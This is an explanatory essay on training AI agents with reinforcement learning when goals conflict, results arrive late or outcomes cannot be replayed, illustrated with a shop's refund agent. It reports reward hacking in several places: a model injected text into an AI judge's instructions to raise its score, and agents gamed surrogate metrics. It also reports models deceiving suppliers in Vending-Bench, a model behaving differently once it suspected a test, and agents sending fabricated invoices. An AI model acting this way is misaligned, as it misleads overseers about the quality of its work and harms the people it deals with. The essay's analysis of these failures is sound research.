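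A more effective rule gave the length reward only to correct responses, so the model couldn't collect the easy reward alone. With this rule and GDPO, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 57.7% on AIME, higher than before training, and 12.3% of its responses were too long. The rule put correctness ahead of length, which weighting the rewards had failed to do. A shop could similarly give its agent credit for revenue only when the reply is lawful.

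Other researchers soon adopted GDPO. *C-MORAL* (2026) uses it to design molecules with several desired properties, and *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses it to train search agents.

### When can one number represent a goal?

Reinforcement learning researchers have long debated whether a single reward can capture every goal. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which is that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives over time.

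Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when this is true. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, where a history is everything the agent observes and does. The preferences also cover gambles, such as a coin toss between two histories. A goal then has to meet five conditions, which they call axioms:

1. Completeness. For any two options, the shop prefers one or is indifferent. It can't simply have no view.
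2. Transitivity. If the shop prefers a replacement to a half refund, and a half refund to a refusal, it also prefers a replacement to a refusal.
3. Independence. If the shop prefers a replacement to a half refund, it still does when a coin toss may bring about some third outcome instead, as long as that outcome and its probability are the same either way.
4. Continuity. If a half refund ranks between a replacement and a refusal, there's some gamble between those two that the shop finds exactly as good as the half refund.
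5. Temporal γ-indifference. Adding the same step to the start of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a fixed factor γ, which is between 0 and 1 and can depend only on that step.

The first four axioms are the standard ones from the theory of rational choice, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s. They guarantee that a single number can rank complete histories. The fifth lets us split that number into a reward for each step. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences meet all five axioms if and only if they can be represented by a rule for discounting later steps and a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step.

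Goals with a rule about averages can fail this test. Bowling and colleagues give an abstract example, and the refund scores provide a concrete one. Suppose the shop wants as much revenue as possible while keeping average satisfaction at 4 or more. It prefers half refunds, which score 4 for satisfaction and 4 for revenue, to refusals, at (0, 10), because refusals break the rule. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether each customer gets a full refund or the shop's usual choice. The average is (7, 2) if that choice is a half refund and (5, 5) if it is a refusal. Both meet the rule and the second earns more, so the shop now prefers refusals. This reversal breaks independence, so no single reward can represent the goal.

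If the shop required every customer's satisfaction to be at least 4, the problem would disappear, because the reward could be the revenue score with a huge penalty whenever satisfaction is below 4.

In practice, completeness may be the hardest axiom for a shop's preferences to satisfy. Bowling and colleagues distinguish indifference from having no preference at all. A manager who has never considered how much revenue a satisfied customer is worth has no preference for a reward to represent.

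### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, found goals that a Markov reward can't express. One is to cross a grid by always moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is. Four policies meet this goal, one for each direction, but a reward that depends only on the agent's position and its next move can't make all four better than every other policy.

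A refund desk can have the same problem. Suppose Anna and Ben make identical requests, and the shop would accept refunding both or refusing both, but not treating them differently. The reward scores each request separately. The totals for "refund both" and "refuse both" therefore add up to the same amount as the totals for the two unequal treatments, because each pair uses the same four rewards. If both equal treatments earn the highest possible total, both unequal treatments must earn it too. A weighted sum therefore scores deciding each request by coin toss as highly as treating Anna and Ben alike.

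Such goals aren't rare. Abel and colleagues generated random tasks in small artificial environments, defining each task as a set of acceptable policies. In nearly all the settings they tried, a Markov reward, which ignores history, could express only some of the tasks. They assumed a finite environment and policies without randomness. They also provided an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable Markov reward if one exists.

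These limits matter less for RLVR than they seem to, because a verifier usually scores a complete attempt and can base the reward on everything in it. On the grid, a verifier could check whether the agent ever changed direction. But the refund agent's verifier would normally score Anna's case and Ben's case separately. To reward consistency, someone would have to build a check that compares cases.

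Another option is to use several rewards. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that a vector of Markov rewards can always pick out a chosen set of policies, provided the policies involve no randomness. Bowling and colleagues reply that gaining this extra power requires violating at least one of their five axioms. The two results are compatible, because one reward is enough for developers who accept all the axioms, while those with good reason to reject one may need more.

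### Is reward enough?

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Reward is enough* that intelligence and its abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". For example, an agent that earns a point for every round pebble it collects might have to learn about tides, build tools and persuade people to help. They acknowledged that tasks can have several objectives, but wrote that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of them.

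Vamplew and colleagues accept that a single reward could produce some abilities, such as knowledge and imitation. They disagree that it's the best basis for general intelligence, for several reasons:

- Weighted combinations exclude some good compromises, as with the half refund.
- An agent that has seen only the total can't adapt quickly when priorities change. If the shop decides that revenue matters more this year, an agent that learned about each objective separately can adjust almost immediately.
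- Separate scores make decisions easier to explain. The shop could find out that the agent refused a refund because it put too much weight on revenue.
- Maximising one simple quantity without limit is dangerous. They compare the pebble collector to a well-known thought experiment in which a superintelligent AI uses up all the world's resources to make paperclips.

They also argue that a single reward is a special case of several rewards, rather than the reverse. A single reward is a vector of length one, so methods that handle vectors of rewards also handle single rewards.

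Silver and colleagues ask whether maximising reward could produce intelligence, while most of these objections concern whether the result would be useful and safe, so the two sides are partly answering different questions. Even an agent with separate scores has to pick one action, and Vamplew and colleagues give theirs a utility function to do it. For such an agent, the practical disagreement is about when to combine the scores. Combining them before training is simpler, but combining them afterwards lets people see the options before they choose.

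### What happens to objectives that nobody measures?

So far the shop has had a score for everything it cares about. Economists studied what happens without one long before language models existed.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked why so many workers get a fixed wage even when their employers could measure part of their performance. They used the example of teachers whose pay depends on test scores. Critics feared that these teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills, which the tests didn't cover. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina was caught giving students the answers to a state test to improve her rating.

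In one version of their model, a homeowner hires a builder. The builder divides effort between finishing on time, which is measurable, and things like courtesy and attention to detail, which are not. The pay is:

pay = fixed amount + bonus rate × measured performance

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best bonus rate is zero. With any positive bonus, the builder earns more from an hour spent on speed than from an hour spent on care, so the builder puts all their effort into speed. Without one, the builder gains nothing by favouring either and is willing to divide the time as the homeowner asks.

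The proof depends on strong assumptions:

- Effort moves freely between the tasks, and the builder's cost depends only on the total.
- The builder will do a certain amount of work without a bonus.
- The unmeasured part is essential, so a job done with no care at all is worthless.

The conclusion can change if the tasks support each other. If teaching basic skills also makes it easier to teach creative thinking, a bonus for test scores becomes more attractive. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest dividing the work, so that one person does the easily measured tasks under strong incentives and another does the rest.

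The builder is only an analogy for a language model, which doesn't get tired or expect wages. But GRPO has a close counterpart to a fixed wage. If every attempt earns the same reward, training changes nothing, and the refund agent keeps whatever courtesy it learned earlier. That could be better than rewarding it only for closing cases quickly.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an AI system whose objective covers only some of the attributes of the world that people care about. People want more of every attribute, but resources are limited, so increasing one eventually means giving up some of another. The system keeps improving its objective as far as it can.

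Their first theorem is that if this process converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the system could still lower an omitted attribute further to improve one that the objective includes.

This isn't always a disaster, since the lowest level might be tolerable. Their second theorem gives conditions under which it is a disaster. Roughly, pushing the world too far in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. If both conditions hold, the total value to people eventually drops below any given level.

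They illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. If the designers reward only revenue and engagement, the total can at first rise to 20, when all four are at 5. But the system continues until revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 each and the other two have fallen to their minimum, zero in this example. The total is then about 14.1, less than at the start, even though the combined value of revenue and engagement has risen from 2 to 14.1.

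This suggests that training on an incomplete reward can be useful if it stops early enough. DeepSeek's decision to use preference-based rewards for only the last 400 steps of R1's training is consistent with that, although the theorem doesn't give a stopping point. Real training may also stop far short of the theorem's limit, or improve omitted attributes by accident, since a clearer reply can both save the shop money and please the customer.

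Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The system could leave the attributes missing from its objective as they are, but that's difficult when nobody has listed them. Or people could regularly update the objective to cover what currently matters most. Regular updates guarantee improvement if the system changes the world slowly enough between them and doesn't waste resources.

An objective can also cause harm even when it leaves nothing out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that gets a small reward for reaching a useful intermediate stage. If the reward for the final goal is 20 times as large but the goal takes a very long time to reach again, the agent gets more reward per step by staying at the intermediate stage forever. Similarly, a refund agent that got a small reward for each helpful question might keep asking questions and never decide on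 the refund.

### Finding the front and choosing a point

One of the two separate problems in a task with several objectives is finding the Pareto front. Given scores for each objective, a computer can do this through optimisation, searching for better policies and discarding any that another policy beats. Vamplew and colleagues propose that an AI system should first learn a set of policies, one for each way of valuing the objectives.

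The other problem is to choose a point on the front. Better optimisation can't solve this alone, because every remaining option is better than the others in some respect. The choice needs a weight, a priority rule or some other ranking, and this has to come from outside the scores. In the scheme that Vamplew and colleagues propose, an overseer reviews the results of the chosen policy and can then select a different one without retraining the system. They add that engineers usually aren't experts in ethics or law and may not bear the responsibility for how people use the system. (Who should set the weights is a separate question, and it also arises when developers write rubrics.)

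Developers already make such choices, and often report them in a line of a paper's appendix. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) trains search agents on a score for the answer plus 0.25 times a score for finding useful documents. Both scores run from 0 to 1, so a completely right answer always gets a higher total than a completely wrong one. But a partly right answer can get a lower total than a worse answer. An answer that scores 0.5 with no useful documents gets 0.5 in total, while one that scores 0.3 with all the documents gets 0.55. Before settling on 0.25, the researchers checked how different weights would change the rankings of saved attempts, which shows how much the weight matters but not which ranking is right.

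Better optimisation can make the weights easier to choose. Suppose the shop's agent discovers that repairing the shoes scores (6, 6), which beats the half refund and the coin toss on both objectives. A weighted sum now selects the repair for any weight on satisfaction between 0.4 and 0.6, so the shop no longer has to set the weight very precisely. But at a weight of 0.7 the agent would still refund everyone, and at 0.3 it would still refuse.

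## What goes wrong when results come late and cannot be replayed?

Even after the shop decides how to weigh customer loyalty against revenue, it has to wait months for each loyalty score and can't replay a case to try a different reply. Developers have four main remedies: early measurements, rewards for intermediate steps, simulated workplaces and learning on the job. Each helps with part of the problem, but none reveals the real result sooner.

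### Four difficulties

Tasks with late results can be hard for several reasons, which often occur together but need different solutions:

- **Waiting time.** A shop with a million customers has plenty of data on loyalty, but it still has to wait six months to learn whether a new customer stays.
- **Credit assignment.** This means working out which of many earlier actions caused a later result. A long maths solution has this problem without any wait, because a program can check the answer in a second but can't tell which of 20,000 tokens were responsible for it.
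- **Few independent trials.** A founder may build one company in ten years, and a lawyer can argue a particular case only once.
- **A changing world.** A day trader knows the profit by the evening, but tomorrow's market will be different, so a strategy that worked today may fail.

More computing power helps with credit assignment by letting the model make more attempts, but it doesn't make customers decide faster or give a founder more companies to practise on. As Dwarkesh points out, businesses, court cases and elections happen in the real world, so nobody can rerun them thousands of times with small changes to find out which action worked.

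### How many customers one lesson takes

Suppose 50% of the customers who ask for a refund are still buying from the shop six months later, and a new refund policy would raise this to 52%. To find out, the shop gives half of its customers the old policy and half the new one. Statisticians have a rule of thumb for the number of people each group needs:

n ≈ 16 × σ² / δ²

δ is the difference the shop wants to detect, and σ² is the variance, which measures how much customers differ from one another. For a yes-or-no result with probability p, the variance is p × (1 − p), or 0.25 when p is 50%. The 16 comes from the conventional standards of a 5% risk of seeing a difference when there is none and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. These correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors, and 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² is 15.7, which rounds to 16.

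The shop therefore needs about 16 × 0.25 / 0.02² = 10,000 customers in each group, and half a year. Smaller improvements need far more customers:

| Rise in retention | Customers in each group |
|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 400 |
| 5 percentage points | 1,600 |
| 2 percentage points | 10,000 |
| 1 percentage point | 40,000 |

A large shop can find 20,000 customers to test a policy on, but it can make only two improvements a year if each new policy builds on the result of the last test. At that rate, R1-Zero's 10,400 training updates would take 5,200 years. A founder is much worse off, because finding out whether a strategy raises a company's chance of survival from 50% to 60% would take about 400 companies that use it and 400 that don't.

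Detecting a rise in the share of passing programs from 50% to 52% also takes about 20,000 attempts. But if each attempt lasts ten minutes and 1,000 run at once, the test takes 200 minutes. R1-Zero made about 20,000 attempts in 39 updates.

Two updates a year is a little pessimistic, because training can work without proof that each update was right. GRPO makes many small changes based on noisy rewards, and much of the noise averages out. The shop could also enrol new customers every week and, after the first six months, get new results every week. But those results would be about the agent as it was six months earlier, and the more it had changed since then, the less they would help improve its current replies.

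Customers change too. A policy that won its test in June might lose in December, after a competitor has started offering free returns. A bigger test in June wouldn't have revealed this.

### Many actions, one result

By the same formula, long tasks are hard to learn from even when checking is instant. An agent might make 100 independent decisions, each of which adds or removes one point with equal probability, and receive the total as its reward. To learn whether one decision helped, we can compare attempts in which it went one way with attempts in which it went the other. The average rewards differ by 2 points, while the other 99 decisions add a variance of 99, so the comparison takes 16 × 99 / 2² = 396 attempts on each side.

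With 1,000 decisions it takes about 4,000 attempts. The number of attempts grows in proportion to the number of decisions, and each attempt is longer. Real decisions are rarely independent, which usually makes the problem harder. For example, a generous refund might only help if the agent also apologised.

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord analyses the problem in terms of information, measured in bits. One bit is the information gained from answering a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

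In pretraining, the model predicts each token and then receives the real one. Picking one token out of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but a trained model can partly predict the next token from the text before it, so the real token adds less information than that. Ord estimates that it provides only about 3 bits for most of pretraining. As a rough check, he divides the storage capacity of GPT-4's parameters (about 3 × 10¹³ bits) by the size of its training data (about 10¹³ tokens), which also gives 3 bits per token.

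In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward, the model gets at most one bit for a whole attempt:

| Training | Tokens before the model learns anything | Information per token |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1 | about 3 bits |
| Hard reasoning problem | more than 10,000 | less than 0.0001 bits |
| Agent task that takes a person 1.5 hours | about 1 million | less than 0.000001 bits |

He based the 10,000 tokens on published figures for DeepSeek-R1, which used about 12,000 tokens on AIME problems in its first version and 23,000 in a later one. The million is a guess, because AI developers don't publish the figure. On these numbers, a token of pretraining provides at least 30,000 times as much information as a token of reasoning practice, and about 3 million times as much as a token of long agent work.

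One bit is also the best case. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average information in the result is:

information = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

The model learns very little from a result that the trainers could have predicted. A pass/fail result carries an average of 1 bit of information when the success rate is 50%, 0.29 bits at 5% and 0.08 bits at 1%.

Ord calls these figures upper limits. The model may not absorb everything in its pretraining data, and a lot of that data is useless, such as the exact wording of a hasty forum comment. By contrast, knowing whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant. A reward with partial marks can carry more than one bit, though he doubts that a model could use more than a few.

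R1-Zero is good evidence that a model can improve a lot from very little reward information. Its 5.3 million attempts gave it at most 5.3 million bits about which answers were correct, or two-thirds of a megabyte, yet its accuracy on AIME rose fivefold. Presumably the pretrained model already had most of the necessary skills, and the rewards only had to make it use them. A model would have to learn much more from rewards for work that the internet hardly describes, such as finding out what keeps a particular shop's customers loyal.

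The gap widens as tasks get longer. Ord quotes the software entrepreneur Steve Newman on training for month-long projects: "One bit of learning per month is a slow way to ..."

### Early measurements

The obvious way to avoid the wait is to reward a surrogate outcome, an early measurement that stands in for a later result. Doctors use tumour size as a surrogate for survival, and the shop could use whether the customer buys anything in the next 14 days.

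Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, provide a systematic way to do this with several early measurements at once:

1. Use past records to work out how well the early measurements predict the long-term result.
2. Run a short experiment and take the early measurements in both groups.
3. Turn each person's early measurements into a predicted long-term result, called the surrogate index, and compare the averages of the two groups.

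Suppose past records show that 80% of customers who buy again within 14 days are still customers after six months, compared with 40% of the rest. Under the current policy, 25% buy again within 14 days, so the predicted retention is 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 40% = 50%. If a new policy raises that share to 30%, the predicted retention rises to 52%. The shop can detect the increase in quick purchases in two weeks with about 1,200 customers in each group. Measuring the change in retention directly would take six months and about 10,000 customers in each group.

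This depends on three assumptions:

- **Unconfoundedness.** After allowing for what the shop knew about customers beforehand, who gets the new policy is unrelated to how they would behave. Random assignment takes care of this.
- **Surrogacy.** The policy affects the long-term result only through the early measurements. Once the shop knows whether a customer bought within 14 days, knowing which policy the customer got adds nothing to the prediction.
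- **Comparability.** Early purchases predict loyalty in the experiment as well as they did in the past records.

Surrogacy is the hardest assumption to justify. The shop can't test it with these two datasets, because the experiment lacks the long-term result and the past records don't show who would have received the new policy.

Athey and colleagues tested whether early results could stand in for late ones, using data from a Californian job-training programme that had followed people in four places for nine years. They hid the long-term results for one place, Riverside, and tried to estimate them from early results there and records from the other three. Six quarters of data were enough to get close to the programme's real nine-year effect on employment. The standard error was 35% smaller than with the real long-term data, equivalent to having about 2.4 times as many participants. The researchers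 suggest building a library of surrogates, early measures that have predicted long-term results in several studies, so that later researchers don't have to assume that each new one works.

Surrogates have also worked for business decisions. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), a surrogate index based on more than one month of data gave nearly the same estimates as 18 months of real revenue. A policy chosen to maximise early revenue directly did not detectably beat the status quo, so it matters how the early measurements are combined.

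*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest collection of industry experience. It draws on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most experiments in the industry last two weeks or less. The participants agreed that a change that helps in the short run rarely hurts in the long run. At Netflix, for example, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of 200 experiments.

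The exceptions, where short-term and long-term results differed, often involved quality. Facebook turned off some of its defences against clickbait and similar content for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. Facebook also tried sending people fewer, more relevant notifications, and those people spent less time on the site at first but more after a year.

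### Why training can break a surrogate

The Netflix figure is encouraging, but it covers changes that people designed for ordinary reasons, whereas training reinforces whatever raises the surrogate. One workshop participant described a platform that finds a link between users' activity after 7 days and after 60 days. The platform could then notify everyone every 7 days, which would increase 7-day activity and destroy its value as a predictor.

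The refund agent could do the same by learning to offer every customer a large discount voucher that expires after 14 days. If the share who buy again within that time rises from 25% to 60%, the surrogate index predicts that retention will rise to 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 40% = 64%. But if the additional buyers only came for the discount, they may be no more likely to stay than the customers who didn't buy, in which case retention will still be 50%. The surrogacy assumption then fails, because a quick purchase made with a voucher doesn't predict retention as well as quick purchases did before.

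Retention can fall while a surrogate for it, such as clicks, rises. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows how hidden causes contribute to it. For example, if people with more free time both click more and stay longer, estimates based on past records will overstate how much extra clicks would improve retention.

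The shop can protect itself by still measuring six-month retention for some customers and checking the surrogate against it. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that even a few long experiments are valuable for this, and that nothing replaces them. The researchers also found that a surrogate works best for the same kinds of changes it was built from. An agent in training keeps producing new kinds of replies, so its surrogate would need frequent checks, each taking six months.

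### Rewards for intermediate steps

Another remedy is to reward progress during an attempt. This makes credit assignment easier, but the agent may learn to collect the intermediate rewards and never finish the task, like the refund agent that kept asking helpful questions.

Potential-based shaping avoids this. The designer gives every stage of the task a number called its potential, written Φ, which estimates how promising that stage is. Each step then earns the change in potential:

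extra reward = Φ(new stage) − Φ(old stage)

(If later rewards count for less by a factor γ, the first term becomes γ × Φ(new stage).) The potential is zero at the start and at the end. A refund case might look like this:

| What the agent does | Potential afterwards | Extra reward |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the order | 0.3 | +0.3 |
| Learns how the shoes broke | 0.6 | +0.3 |
| Asks the same question again | 0.6 | 0 |
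| Decides and closes the case | 0 | −0.6 |

The extra rewards from shaping add up to zero over any complete attempt, because any potential the agent gains along the way is subtracted by the end. The total is therefore just the final reward, so shaping can't change which policy is best.

For the same reason, shaping has no effect on the basic form of GRPO, which uses only the total reward for each attempt. It helps algorithms that evaluate each action by the rewards that come after it. If the agent asks good questions and then makes a terrible decision, the final reward is 0 and the rewards from the decision onwards add up to −0.6, so the decision is penalised more than the questions.

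The designer still has to know which stages are promising. A bad potential won't change which policy is best, but it can slow training so much that the agent never finds that policy. Shaping doesn't make the final reward arrive sooner either. If that reward is six-month retention, the agent gets +0.6 for its questions on the day, but the rest of the reward can't be calculated for another six months.

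### Simulated workplaces

A simulation can shorten the wait for results and allow as many attempts as the developer can pay for. Barber and Denain describe the market for simulated workplaces in Epoch AI's newsletter, drawing on interviews with 18 people at companies that build or use them. These products consist of an environment and a set of tasks. The environment is the software the model works in, such as a copy of Airbnb, Excel or a company's customer database. Each task has an instruction, such as "find the cheapest two-bedroom flat for these dates", and a grader, such as a program that compares the model's answer with the correct one.

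A single copy of Excel can support hundreds of tasks. In coding, an environment often has just one, because it's cheap to set up another software project. Developers mainly use these products for reinforcement learning, though they also use them as tests and to collect good examples for the model to imitate. The prices vary widely:

| Item | Typical cost |
|---|---|
| Basic copy of a website | about $20,000 |
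| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| One task | $200 to $2,000 |
| Computing power to train on one task | about $2,400 |

A developer who bought the Slack copy and 500 tasks at $1,000 each would pay $800,000, and then about $1.2 million for computing power. Buying cheaper tasks can therefore cost more overall, because a bad task wastes computing power too. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had considered paying more than $1 billion for environments over the next year.

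Quality is the main problem, and the interviewees worried most about reward hacking, which takes many rounds of testing to prevent. One researcher complained that many companies use AI to produce buggy copies of websites that are useless for training. Tasks also have to be difficult but possible. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2% to 3%, and one suggested retiring a task once the model succeeds about 70% of the time. Finding experts to write the tasks was easier than managing them and checking their work.

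Training of this kind can work well on narrow office tasks. In *Scaling Enterprise Agent Performance with Reinforcement Learning via Verifiable Feedback Loops* (Chan, Kalmath and colleagues, 2025), the data company Scale AI trained models to write database queries for a global insurance company, using 506 examples by experts. Training raised accuracy from 18.8% to 40.6%, and the best model reached 46.9%. A much larger model without this training scored 21.9%. Scale AI sells such services, so it had a reason to publish its successes.

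Some of the insurance queries used today's date, so their right answers would have changed from one day to the next. Chan and colleagues fixed the date so that every attempt faced the same conditions. This is sensible for training, but it shows how a simulation can be made replayable by leaving out changes that happen in the real world.

In their other project, they trained a model to answer questions about contracts, and an AI judge compared each answer to a lawyer's. The model learned to exploit a flaw in the judge by adding a line saying that the question was unanswerable, formatted so that the judge would mistake it for part of its own instructions. Between training steps 100 and 300, the model's score rose from 71% to 90%. When a repaired judge graded the same two versions of the model, the earlier one scored 56% and the later one 32%. GPT-5's score fell only from 76% to 73% with the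 repaired judge, so the new judge wasn't simply stricter with every model.

Neither project had a delayed result, because a program or judge could grade each answer immediately. A simulator for the refund desk would need simulated customers who decide whether to come back. Someone would have to write the rules for those decisions, and the agent would learn those rules, but a shop that already knew what made its customers stay would have little need for the simulation.

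### A simulated year of business

Simulated businesses are a useful test of whether models can handle long tasks. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a vending machine in San Francisco for a simulated year. It starts with $500, finds suppliers by email, negotiates prices, stocks the machine and pays a $2 daily fee. Suppliers may cheat or go bankrupt, and customers can demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year.

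A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and 60 to 100 million output tokens. If developers trained a model on the final balance alone, even a balance stored as a 32-bit number would provide only about one bit of feedback for every 2 or 3 million tokens.

These were some of the average scores in September 2026, including those from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026):

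| Model | Final balance (to the nearest $100) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |

Models have become much more reliable at running a simulated vending business. In the original *Vending-Bench* (2025), one run of Claude 3.5 Sonnet collapsed after about 18 simulated days. The model treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived, failed to stock the machine, and sent emails announcing that the business had closed. The best models now make about 30 times their starting money, but there is still room for improvement. Andon Labs once estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000.

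*AutoVend* (2026) tests agents on a network of vending machines, where every visit to restock one costs money. Four of the five agents did worse than a fixed set of rules for managing stock.

A high balance doesn't mean the model ran the business well in other respects. Andon Labs found that all three models in its September test deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. The test didn't score honesty, and a simulated supplier can't sue or warn other suppliers.

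Models can also notice that they are in a simulation. Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th at running a simulated vending machine business, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report. It recalled from a paper about the test that every product had a set price sensitivity and base level of sales. When a supplier went bankrupt or a customer complained, it suspected a trick. It also placed small orders and so missed wholesale prices. Its low rank may reflect how it behaves in tests more than its ability to run a business.

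### Real businesses over three days

Andon Labs has since run a real-world test, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which three leading models each started five online businesses. All 15 businesses lost money, and they made only 12 sales in total. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business had $1,000, a bank account and a web browser. The rules banned human help and unsolicited messages to potential customers.

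GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales but lost an average of $203, because it spent more. Profit after 77 hours is therefore a poor proxy for business success. A model trained to maximise it would learn to spend nothing, since most new companies lose money in their first three days. Five businesses per model are also far too few to rank the models by ability.

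An earlier experiment with fewer restrictions went worse. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports that seven models were each given $300 and a computer and told to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had no revenue. One had sent strangers invoices for $12,431 for work it hadn't done, and another had sent mass emails to job seekers. Almost all of them chose to stay inactive for most of the time. Real attempts like these can harm other people, which is another reason developers can't simply run thousands of them.

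### Learning on the job

Dwarkesh argues that models should learn from the work they already do. He estimates that AI developers use 30% to 50% of their computing power to serve users, and that this does almost nothing to improve the model. Yet only real work shows what people want from the model, how their organisations operate and which mistakes the model tends to make.

A model can learn quickly within a single session because everything that has happened is in its context. But this is lost when the session ends, and the context can't grow forever. Dwarkesh calculates that Llama 3 70B, an older open model, uses about 35 million times as much storage for each token in its context as for each token of its training data. People who learn a job remember a few useful lessons rather than a full transcript of every day.

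Changing the parameters is a more compact way to store what a model learns, but it normally takes a huge number of examples. Cursor's autocomplete feature learns from its users this way, but it handles over 400 million requests a day and learns the same thing from all of them, which is what suggestions people accept. A refund agent at one shop has far fewer examples to learn from.

One promising answer is on-policy self-distillation, in which a model learns from a better-informed copy of itself. "On-policy" means that it practises on its own attempts. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues developed a version for learning from feedback in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026):

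1. The model, in the role of student, attempts a task with only the usual information.
2. The environment returns feedback in words, such as an error message from a program.
3. The same model, now in the role of teacher, gets the task and the feedback. It doesn't write a new answer. It goes through the student's attempt and calculates, at each point, how likely it would have been to choose each possible next token.
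4. Training makes the student's probabilities more like the teacher's. Tokens that the teacher finds more likely become more common, and those it finds less likely become rarer.
5. The student then makes new attempts without the feedback, and the cycle repeats.

Each token gets its own advantage:

advantage = log(teacher's probability / student's probability)

In one example, a user asks for a program that lists all numbers from 1 to n, then says that n shouldn't be included. The student had written a range that ends at n + 1. Suppose the student gave the "+ 1" a probability of 90%, and the teacher, which has seen the feedback, gives it 10%. The advantage of that token is log(0.1 / 0.9) = −2.2. The two mostly agree on the rest of the program, so the other advantages are close to zero. GRPO would have given every token in the failed attempt the same negative advantage.

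This directly improves credit assignment. On a set of recent programming problems, a model with eight billion parameters scored 48.8% with self-distillation and 41.2% with GRPO. Self-distillation matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. The model can also learn when every attempt fails, because error messages differ even when all the rewards are zero. On very hard problems, self-distillation found solutions with about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling.

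Hübotter and colleagues also tested where the gain came from by averaging the advantages over each attempt, so that every token in it got the same value, as in GRPO. The model still beat GRPO, so the feedback helps even when it isn't applied to individual tokens, though it helps more when it is.

Self-distillation needs a model that can diagnose its own mistakes. With a weaker 1.5-billion-parameter model, it did worse than GRPO. The teacher also has to change slowly. When it was always identical to the latest student, accuracy peaked at 36.1% and training eventually broke down.

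The kind of feedback also matters. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026), the teacher sees a correct solution. Kara and Ersoy found in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (2026) that this pushes the student to change even its correct steps, because another solution will use different words and methods. Comments on the student's individual steps worked 5.3 percentage points better than a reference solution and 16.1 points better than GRPO.

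Dwarkesh also notes that once the student makes a mistake, the rest of its attempt builds on that mistake, so the teacher's feedback on the later tokens isn't very useful. He suggests having the teacher rewrite the attempt from the mistake onwards.

The bigger limitation for late results is that the teacher can use only the feedback that has arrived so far. In the programming experiments, the feedback came from tests that ran within seconds. At the refund desk, it would include a customer's angry reply, but not whether that customer left three months later. The teacher may also generalize wrongly from a single case, and self-distillation would then train that error into the model.

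Dwarkesh imagines that by the end of 2027 a model could work alongside someone for a week, get a thumbs up or down, and absorb what it learned if the verdict was good. This would produce far more feedback than waiting for companies to succeed or fail. But a thumbs up after a week is still a surrogate outcome, and a model could learn to get it with work whose flaws don't show until the following month.

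## What if the right answer depends on law, culture or the organisation?

Even immediate feedback can mislead a model if the right answer depends on something the model can't see. A shop may lawfully refuse a refund in Seattle but break the law by giving the same reply in Berlin. Telling the model where the customer lives often solves the problem. Adding such context works less well when standards change, and it can't settle cases where people who know all the facts disagree about what a good answer is.

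### One request, two laws

Suppose a customer buys shoes online, changes their mind ten days after delivery and asks for a refund, though nothing is wrong with the shoes. In the EU the customer is generally entitled to one, because online buyers can cancel within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, according to the European Union's *Returns* page. They usually pay the return postage. The exceptions include made-to-order goods, perishable food, unsealed software and anything bought from a private individual.

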